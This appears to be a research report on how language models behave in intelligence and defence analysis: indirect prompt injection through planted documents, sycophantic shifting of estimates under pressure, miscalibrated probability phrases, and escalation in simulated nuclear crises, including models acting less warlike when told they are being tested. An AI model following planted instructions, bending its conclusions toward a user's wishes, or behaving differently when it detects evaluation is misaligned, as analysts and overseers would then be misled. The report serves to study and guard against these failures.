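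A planted document can do something else that has no close parallel in ordinary disinformation. It can contain text that the model treats as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The system gives the model its standing instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark the pages as material to read and train the model to disregard any orders in them, but the model learns this distinction from examples and may fail on wording it has not met. (Text planted in the training data is a separate danger, and screening the retrieved pages would not reveal it.)

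A planted instruction can do more harm than a false claim. The model can weigh a false claim about the brigade against the other reports, but an instruction to leave out anything about the rail yard, if the model followed it, would affect how it handled all of them, and the analyst would see no sign of the omission. The experiments on track records and repetition did not include documents with planted instructions, so GPT-6 Sol's perfect score on swapped records is no evidence that it would resist them.

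### What a single document cannot reveal

People are also misled by planted documents and by repetition. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines officer, attached a briefcase of official letters and left it in the sea off Spain. The letters suggested that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily, and German intelligence believed them. Schuster and colleagues cite experiments, going back to 1977, in which people rated a claim as more accurate after encountering it twice. In one experiment they cite, repetition outweighed the credibility of the source.

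Human analysts have some advantages over a model. An analyst would be suspicious of a newspaper article that told her to ignore her other reports, and a forgery that fools her may not fool her colleague. If both use the same model, one document can mislead them both. However, an agency can test deceptions on a model hundreds of times before relying on it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests asking the model the same question with a verified update, with a plausible false update, and with insufficient evidence, then counting how often it changes its answer when it should and when it should not. Both counts are needed because a model that accepted every new document would do very well on the verified updates.

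Neither kind of reader can detect a good forgery from its text alone. By Bayes' theorem, reading a document multiplies the odds that it is genuine by

P(text | genuine) ÷ P(text | planted).

A careless forger leaves mistakes that push this ratio well below 1, but a careful one writes what a genuine source would have written, so the ratio stays close to 1 and closer reading doesn't help. The useful evidence is then outside the document: who published it, whether the site existed a month ago, how many other pages carry the same wording, and whether anyone with separate access reports the same thing. A retrieval system that passes only the best-matching paragraph to the model removes most of that evidence.

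## Do language models keep to their conclusions under pressure and state uncertainty well?

Language models often shift their conclusions towards what the user seems to want, and in one 2026 experiment the most accurate models tended to shift the most. Models interpret phrases such as "very likely" much as people do, but their own use of those phrases can be a poor indicator of whether they are right. The best automated forecasting systems still performed nearly as well as expert human forecasters during 2026.

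Intelligence analysts have long faced pressure to fit their assessments to a superior's wishes. ICD 203 requires analysts to be objective and to keep their assessments independent of political considerations. But if a minister has already told the press that the brigade will attack, an analyst can shift her assessment towards that view without being ordered to and without writing a false sentence. She can give the four reports of empty trains a little less weight and choose "likely" over "roughly even chance". A model that helps her draft the paper won't prevent this if it also favours the minister's view.

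### How training can teach a model to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user or with the framing of a question. One likely cause is training on human preferences. Developers show people pairs of answers and train a second network to predict which answer they will choose. This network gives each answer a score, and developers usually fit the scores so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

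Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees with the user and people choose it 55% of the time. The agreeable answer then scores higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. When developers train the model towards higher scores, it can raise its score by that amount by agreeing whenever a user has revealed an opinion, so a slight preference among raters can make the model strongly inclined to agree.

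People do seem to prefer replies that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants who discussed a personal conflict or imagined themselves in one. Participants rated replies that took their side as 9% to 15% better than those that did not. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were more willing to use it again.

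The same study measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, took the user's side. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so 38 to 55 percentage points more often, according to The Decoder. The models also sided with the writer on 51% of 2,000 forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The advice figures give little information about how often a model stays neutral, because they count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected an action. For a typical model, that was 885 replies to 3,027 questions.

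These questions were about quarrels and manners, with no body of evidence for the model to weigh, and several of the models are now old, so the rates don't carry over to intelligence work. The effect on users may be more relevant. In a live chat about a real conflict, an agreeable model left people about 25% more convinced that they were right. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its influence, and they often described the agreeable models as "objective" or "fair". An analyst who tests a hunch on such a model could become more confident in it and believe that she had received an independent check.

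### Fourteen models and a hospital merger

All four models that the War College examined gave way when an examiner challenged their answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that asking "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer. Pressure can also be part of the original request, where it is harder to notice.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this second kind with simulated data, so they knew the right answer. The data covered five years of monthly prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. By the end, the merger had raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and had no effect in three other departments. The average effect across all six was 4.17%. Because the increases built up slowly, a sound but simple analysis would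 give an estimate of only about 2%, since it would include months when the merger had had little effect. Seasonal patterns, trends and random shocks made the effect harder to find.

Each model received the data with one of three requests. The neutral one began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The other two were to show that hospitals did raise prices and to show that they did not. The data, the question and the available tools stayed the same. The 14 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, and most of them answered each request 30 times. Allen and Peterson then repeated the test with the hospitals relabelled as shops, which brought the total to 2,160 responses.

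They measured what they call intelligence by how far a model's neutral estimates for the departments fell from the true effects, squaring the errors so that large ones counted more. To measure integrity, they compared the neutral estimates with those from the request to show no increase:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate.

A model that found a 2% increase when asked neutrally but 0.5% under pressure would have a compliance of 0.75. If it kept to 2%, its compliance would be zero, which is the ideal.

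The models whose estimates were closest to the truth under the neutral request often changed their estimates most under pressure. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable. The request to show an increase generally raised the leading models' estimates, and the opposite request moved them towards zero. The results for shops followed the same pattern.

The compliance formula may exaggerate this trade-off. Three departments had no real effect, so an accurate model's neutral estimate for them was close to zero, and dividing by it makes small changes look large. A model whose estimate moved from 0.2% to 0% would have a compliance of 1, while a model that wrongly found 10% and moved to 8% would have a compliance of only 0.2, even though its estimate moved ten times as far. But the formula can't explain the whole trade-off, because the leading models' overall estimates also fell sharply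 under pressure, as did their marks on a separate nine-point scale for method and results.

Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more ways to analyse the data, and so has more ways to reach the result the user wants. The analysis should have allowed for the slow build-up of the price increases, but few responses did this. Those that did came mostly from leading models asked to show an increase, which supports the suggestion because allowing for the delay makes the effect look bigger. A reviewer reading one of these analyses would see a respectable method but couldn't tell why the model had chosen it.

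Allen and Peterson argue that a model asked to "show" something could help with the presentation and still report the same estimate. They are replying to the possible objection that such a model, like a barrister, is only doing as it was told. Their standard is the right one for an agency, unless the analyst has openly asked for a one-sided case, such as a devil's advocate would make.

### Do hospital prices stand in for troop movements?

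The experiment resembles intelligence work in an important respect, since its evidence could be treated in several defensible ways. The three reports of the battalion boarding a train may all come from the railway clerk. A model could count them as three reports if asked to show that the brigade has moved, or as one if asked to show that it has not, and neither choice would look absurd. Requests to support a particular conclusion are also quite ordinary. A busy supervisor might well write, "Pull together the evidence that they are preparing to attack."

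However, the hospital data had one correct answer and no one had tampered with them, whereas an analyst must deal with graded reports, gaps in the evidence and possible deception. Allen and Peterson do not claim that their result extends to unstructured judgement. I would guess that models shift their conclusions at least as much on intelligence questions, since vaguer evidence constrains them less, but an explicit rule for weighing graded reports could make them shift less.

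The experiment also had no human analysts for comparison. People reach different conclusions from the same data even when no one presses them. In a 2018 study that Allen and Peterson cite, 29 research teams analysed one dataset and produced odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no effect. To compare them fairly, an agency could give models and analysts the files from old cases, with each of the three requests, and see whose conclusions changed more. It would need cases whose outcomes were not in the models' training text.

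### What calibration means

A model can resist pressure and still misstate how sure it is. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Suppose an agency collects 100 of a model's past judgements, sorts them by the phrase the model used to express probability, and checks what happened. The figures here are invented.

| Phrase | ICD 203 band | Judgements | Came true | Share |
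|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 40 | 27 | 68% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The model uses "likely" accurately but is overconfident when it says "very likely", because those events happened hardly more often than the "likely" ones. Bad luck is possible but unlikely to be the reason. If the true rate were 80%, the lowest the band allows, there would be only about a 4% chance of 27 or fewer of the 40 events happening. The rate for "very unlikely" events also fell outside its band, but with a true rate of 20%, there would be about a one in five chance of six or more of the 20 happening, so the agency should wait for more cases.

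Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If troops cross a certain border in 30% of crises, a model that answered "unlikely" every time would be well calibrated but would never warn anyone. Forecasters therefore often use the Brier score, which is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confidence improves the score only when it is justified.

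### Reading "very likely" and writing it

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 probability phrases. They compared the answers with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. (ICD 203 leaves "possible" out of its scale.)

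The models matched the symmetry of the directive's probability bands more closely than people did. The bands for "likely" and "unlikely" mirror each other, so the numbers given for the two phrases should add up to about 100%. The models' numbers fell short of 100 by 4 points on average, and people's by 15. However, the models saw each phrase on its own. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they already treated as true. A model that reads "the attack is unlikely" in a cable might therefore pass on a different probability from the one the writer meant.

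A model may know what a phrase such as "very likely" means and still use it at the wrong time. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models use such phrases when answering questions, then found the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the answer was correct. For GPT-4o on one set of science questions, these probabilities were far from the ones people assign to the phrases.

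| Phrase | What people mean by it | Best fit to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

These figures are weights fitted to a few hundred questions, and the method averaged the phrases when a reply contained several, so the zero for "likely" does not mean that every "likely" answer was wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model now. The ranking is still worrying, because "I think", at 71%, came out above "almost certain". On school mathematics problems, reading GPT-4o's phrases in their human sense was worse than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

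A model given the ICD 203 table in its instructions may therefore use the right terms for likelihood but still give inaccurate probabilities. To check the probabilities, an agency needs a record of outcomes, like the one in the invented example.

### Forecasts against the experts

Forecasting tournaments provide such records because their questions are later resolved. Metaculus has run a series in which a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the human team, with zero meaning a tie.

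| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a separate public contest that ended in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The forecaster de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that he now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that builds such systems.

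The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since.

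Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest, but some of its points are strong. The people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update theirs. Some questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little in common with what governments ask. The systems could also see prediction-market prices for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten those prices by August. This is stronger evidence against the test than against the models.

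The copying matters most for an agency, because no market gives odds on whether a particular brigade will leave its barracks, and the useful evidence may be secret. The Metaculus result is better evidence here than ForecastBench because its human forecasts are recent, but it still concerns public events.

The successful bots also do more than pass a question to a chatbot. The leading system on ForecastBench breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. Models on their own have done worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 300 prediction-market questions in which leading models were consistently overconfident. Models were also overconfident when they extracted facts from cyber threat reports. An analyst who asks an ordinary assistant for a probability may therefore get a less accurate forecast than the tournament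 systems would give.

### What helps

The easiest remedy is to ask the question without revealing the preferred answer. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who have learnt to do this by asking open questions. If an analyst has to include a colleague's opinion, she can at least put it in the third person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* cites a 2025 finding that models agree more with "I think the answer is X" than with the same opinion in the third person.

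An agency can also tell the model to resist pressure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses one such instruction as a baseline, telling the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. But instructions may not be enough. When models were told to ignore the prestige of scientific papers, their explanations changed more than their choices. Telling a model to be independent could similarly hide its tendency to agree with the user without removing it.

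*SWAY* (2026) tests a more elaborate method, which gives the model ten solved examples. These show it how to identify what the user is assuming, consider what the answer would be under the opposite assumption, and answer from general knowledge before reaching a conclusion. The paper reports a significant reduction in sycophancy on debate questions, but these are very different from a file of graded intelligence reports.

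Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. In an invented example, a model puts the chance that a brigade has moved at 60% when asked neutrally, 75% when asked to show that it has, and 40% when asked to show that it has not. The wording alone would decide whether the analyst's paper said "likely" or "unlikely". The analyst should go back to the reports and find out which ones the model treated differently, because averaging the three answers would hide the problem. If all three answers agree, the framing did not affect them, but they could still all be wrong.

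Miscalibration has the best-measured remedy, which is to adjust a model's probabilities using its past results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That gain is useful because GPT-4.5 trailed superforecasters by only 0.02 on ForecastBench in 2025, although the questions were different. Duan and colleagues fitted their own values to GPT-4o's phrases, which still left an average gap of 13 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. A standard statistical correction then reduced the gap to 3 points.

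In the invented example, the agency would change each "very likely" from the model to "likely". It would need to recheck this adjustment after every model update. The adjustment works only if the model errs in the same way each time, so a correction based on neutral questions could fail if a supervisor asked a leading one.

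## How do language models behave in simulated military crises?

Language models playing national leaders in simulated crises often threaten nuclear force, and in some games they use it. How often they do so depends heavily on the model and on how researchers set up the crisis. The evidence that models escalate more than people would is weaker, because few of the experiments included human players. The results matter to intelligence and defence agencies because an agency that uses a model to estimate whether a brigade has moved may also ask it how to respond.

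### Eight countries and fourteen days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built a simulation that other researchers have since reused. One model plays all eight invented countries, which are named after colours and have goals that sometimes conflict. The simulation starts with an invasion, a cyber attack or no incident, and runs for 14 turns, each representing one day.

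On each turn, the model acting for a country reads a description of all eight countries and a summary of events so far. It writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chooses up to three actions from a menu of 27 that ranges from trade talks to a nuclear strike. It can also send any number of messages. Another model summarises the consequences, and the next day begins. The instructions state that the actions will have real consequences and do not mention a simulation.

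Each action has a score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. A country that opened peace talks ten times and then launched one nuclear attack would total 40, so a few extreme acts can greatly raise a model's average score even if most of its choices are peaceful.

All five models in the 2024 study escalated to some degree, most of them even without an initial incident. They tended to build up arms in response to one another and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched against orders, and that stronger reasoning did not prevent it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the 2024 design to measure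 legal risk and moral harm as well.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both sides assess the situation, forecast the other's next move, and then choose a public signal and a private action. The signal need not match the action, so a model can bluff. Both sides move at once, choosing from 30 options that range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the model intended, and only the side responsible learns that the extra escalation was an accident.

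The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so 7% is a single case.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

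GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The rules of the game help to explain these results. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding was therefore usually a losing move. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and one scenario warned the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. The games show how these models compete when escalation is rewarded, which is a poor guide to what they would advise a government that also has to consider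 how many people would die.

### Do models escalate more than people?

Payne's simulation had no human players, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison between models and people, which would require both to face the same crisis. No government has used nuclear weapons since 1945, which makes the models look reckless, but governments haven't operated under the simulation's rules.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis. The experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president whose carrier group faced many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams had two moves and 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same crisis by simulating a discussion among six players and then choosing actions.

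GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first move, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use an AI weapon for targeting, but all three models were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The second move showed no clear pattern. Payne overstates these mixed results by citing the study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

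The models were also poor substitutes for the experts because describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". An agency that used a model to rehearse a debate among its own officials would probably see little disagreement.

More recently, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with graduate students. The models were given the briefings from four of the students' classroom exercises. Three were about international tensions over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and one was about an American wildfire. In each round, the students had chosen an economic, a security and a political action from menus of three to six options.

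In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, they matched the students 16% to 33% of the time. Random choices from the same number of options would match 17% to 33% of the time, so the models did little or no better than chance in that round. It is unclear how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other.

Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students' choices fell in the middle of the range, which counts against a simple claim that models escalate more than people. But students may not choose as ministers would, and the study of experts in a simulated crisis near Taiwan used models that companies have since replaced. There is no comparison of current models with experienced officials, which is what an agency would most want.

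### How much do models differ?

The evidence that models differ from one another is much stronger. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, varying the countries to produce 66,473 questions. (The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a data company.) Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

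The same two organisations then produced *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 scenarios to eight models and asked every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state can choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers, compared with 40% if they had chosen at random. Every model chose to use nuclear force in fewer than 2% of its answers.

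GPT-5.2 took part in this test as well as in the 21 games, where it used tactical nuclear weapons on 64% of the sides it played. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn, independent of the others, would use nuclear weapons in

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%

of them. The rest presumably comes from the setting, with its opponent, its deadlines and its reward for escalating. A rate from either test therefore says little about the model without a description of the test.

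A model's restraint in a crisis may also not carry over to related questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the 2026 benchmark, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. An agency that wanted help with treaty negotiations would learn little from a model's escalation score.

### Small changes and repeated questions

Some of the differences appear even when the question stays the same. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs of an escalation question produced the same answer only 43% of the time. (The researchers shuffled the order of the options, but found that this had little effect.) In 24% of cases, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked once could get a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike, while a colleague who asked the same question got one to send more ships.

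This variation makes it harder to show that wording matters, because an answer that changes after rewording might have changed anyway. Chupilkin (2026) dealt with this in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* by asking each question ten times. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He set the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost to either low or high, which gave 32 scenarios. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

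The sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This change happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. After adjusting for the lower scores, the study found no clear overall increase in the weight given to civilian deaths.

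Other changes have smaller or less certain effects. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to their nuclear scenarios saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models made nuclear choices in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily an error, since states have different doctrines. Of the answers for China that the researchers reviewed closely, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The pattern was different in the 2025 benchmark, which covered conventional force and older models. There, the United States and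 Britain received more aggressive advice than Russia and China.

The largest change in behaviour across the 21 games was between scenarios with and without deadlines. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons on 17% of the sides it played and lost every game against another model. In games with deadlines, it used them on every side and won 75% of its games. These scenarios differed in more than the deadline, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, a model tested in a slow crisis may behave differently when it is used in a fast one.

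### Games, menus and real decisions

One objection to all these experiments is that a model may treat the crisis as a game and play to win. This objection is reasonable where the rules reward escalation. But Chupilkin found that mentioning a test made models less warlike, so an announced safety test could make a model look more restrained than it would be in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates the same problem without an announcement. Human players also know that they are in an exercise, which is a good reason to compare models with them rather than with historical crises.

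The menu of options could also push models towards dramatic acts. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose a threat when the menu included one. Jensen and colleagues tested for this problem in their nuclear scenarios by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and 39% on other nuclear subjects. Of the 40 alternatives the models proposed, 28 were close to their usual choice, eight were milder and four were more forceful. The original menus therefore distorted some answers, but not consistently towards force. Models also may not use a milder option when they have one, as the eight unused concessions in the 21 games show.

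Payne is concerned that models can influence decisions through tasks such as assessing escalation and selecting targets, even if people make the final choice. He agrees that no one proposes to let a model decide, which is the objection that matters most to an agency, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues add that a commander who comes to follow a model's advice with little thought has in effect let the model decide.

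A model's advice can influence even a careful commander through the options it leaves out. Suppose she asks for three responses to the brigade at the border, and the model offers a nuclear alert, a strike on the rail yard and a large exercise. She makes the decision herself and chooses the exercise because it is the mildest, but the list did not include a telephone call to the other government. The experiments do not show how often this would happen, because they recorded what models chose, not what people did with the advice.

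### What has reduced escalation

Proposals for safeguards are easier to find than measurements of how well they work. In *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy*, a literature review from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Hou and Lax (2026) recommend human intermediaries and rigorous checks on output. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) measured how much a user can control escalation by changing a setting or adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They reran the eight-country simulation with no initial incident ten times for each version, using a small model, Mistral 7B.

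| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes a model's choices less random, so drastic actions that were already rare become rarer. It squares the probability of each option, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model had a 90% chance of opening talks and a 10% chance of mobilising, those chances would become about 99% and 1%.

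The same setting would make matters worse if the most likely choice were the drastic one. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of those answers.

Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked best and also eliminated nuclear attacks from the simulation. But without it there had been an average of only 0.08 attacks per country per run, or about six across eight countries and ten runs, and these could have come from one or two bad runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of models in national security are premature. Results from one small model in one scenario are not enough to support that conclusion, but the remedies take little effort and an agency could easily test them on its own system.

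Instructions can also have unwanted effects. In the Taiwan exercise, the president's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order of priority. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, possibly because it gave more weight to protecting lives than to avoiding escalation, as the president had asked.

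The evidence on training is less direct. In the 2024 simulation, the version of GPT-4 without training on human preferences escalated more than any other model. This suggests that such training helps, but that version also received a shorter history of events, so training was not the only difference. Payne suspects that the same kind of training produced GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, though he had no access to details of how it was trained. If he is right, the training raised the threshold for escalation but did not prevent the model from escalating under a deadline.

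A model can also get a low escalation score while giving bad advice. The score in the eight-country simulation does not record whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would do very well. GPT-5.2 lost territory in open-ended games through its restraint, because its opponents learnt that they could escalate safely. To judge a remedy, an agency would need to measure what the country gave up as well as how far the crisis escalated.

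## Can analysts check what a model tells them, and do they?

An analyst can check much of what a model writes if the system links each claim to the report behind it, but a genuine report can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. In tests of an early system called SmartBook, the citations did not fully support about three in ten sentences. The analysts who tried it also checked its sources less as they got used to it. In a January 2024 exercise, by contrast, senior British officials questioned AI-supported intelligence much more closely than they usually question other intelligence.

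### A system built for checking

Suppose an analyst asks whether the brigade's second battalion has moved to the border. A system built to let her check the answer will already have stored every report with its Admiralty grade, date, origin and security marking. When it splits the reports into passages for searching, it copies those details onto each passage. Otherwise the model might receive a paragraph without its B2 grade, or without the note that the source heard the story secondhand. The search can also use the security markings to exclude reports the analyst isn't cleared to read, so that none of their text reaches the model.

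The system then retrieves the passages relevant to her question, with some surrounding text, and the model answers in separate claims. For each claim, it gives a report number and quotes the words it relies on. Ordinary software can confirm that those words appear in that report, which catches invented references and quotations. A person or a second model has to judge whether the words support the claim, because that depends on their meaning, and a second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

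The system should also keep reported facts apart from inferences. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) does this with "dynamic evidence trees". An "evidential" entry comes from one report and links to it, while a "hypothesis" entry combines several other entries and links to each of them. "The source saw the battalion board a train" would be evidential, and "the battalion is moving to the border" would be a hypothesis. If the agency later learnt that the source had made up his reports, an analyst could follow the links upwards and find every conclusion that depended on him.

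Yousuf and colleagues tested the trees on sets of invented reports that analysts use for training, which hide a plot among irrelevant material. On a set of 41 reports, simply grouping similar documents scored 0.65 out of 1 for picking out the relevant ones, and the full system scored 0.81. But the models' accounts of the plots were superficial. The models were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so we can infer little from this about how a current model would interpret the same reports, though the tree would work with any model.

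Finally, the system records the prompt, the model's version and settings, the passages it received, the model's output, and the analyst's changes. This fills the gaps in the former officers' seven-step record. The record should include passages the model received but did not cite, because they show what it left out. It is still unclear how to verify all this. Air University's research questions include how to check that a model meets ICD 203's requirement for traceability to sources.

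### When a genuine citation fails

Suppose the model writes, "The second battalion reached the border on Tuesday night (report 14)." Report 14 exists, is graded B2 and is about the right battalion. It reads, "On Tuesday night source saw the second battalion boarding a train at the barracks. A clerk told him the train was going to the border."

| Part of the sentence | What report 14 contains | Does it support the sentence? |
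|---|---|---|
| The second battalion | The source names the second battalion | Yes |
| reached the border | The source saw the battalion boarding, and a clerk named the destination | No |
| on Tuesday night | The time of boarding | Only for the departure |

The model has turned a departure into an arrival and a clerk's remark into a fact. A hurried analyst who opens the report may well stop checking after seeing "second battalion", "border" and "Tuesday night" within two lines. Software that compares words would also accept the sentence. A reader will then apply the B2 grade to the soldiers' arrival at the border, although the officer gave it to an account of them boarding a train.

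A single added word can have a similar effect. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system combining web search with a language model that wrote that "Russia and Ukraine" had been using Iranian-made drones in the war, when only Russia had.

### SmartBook, an early example

Gangi Reddy and colleagues built SmartBook to draft situation reports from the news, mainly about the war in Ukraine. It grouped articles into events and had GPT-4 write questions about each event, such as what had motivated an attack. A smaller model picked out sentences that might answer each question, and another scored whether they answered it. A language model then wrote a summary from the five best passages, with citations. Users could click through from the summary to a claim, its source and the surrounding text. SmartBook displayed each outlet's political leaning but, unlike an Admiralty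 grade, did not assess its credibility.

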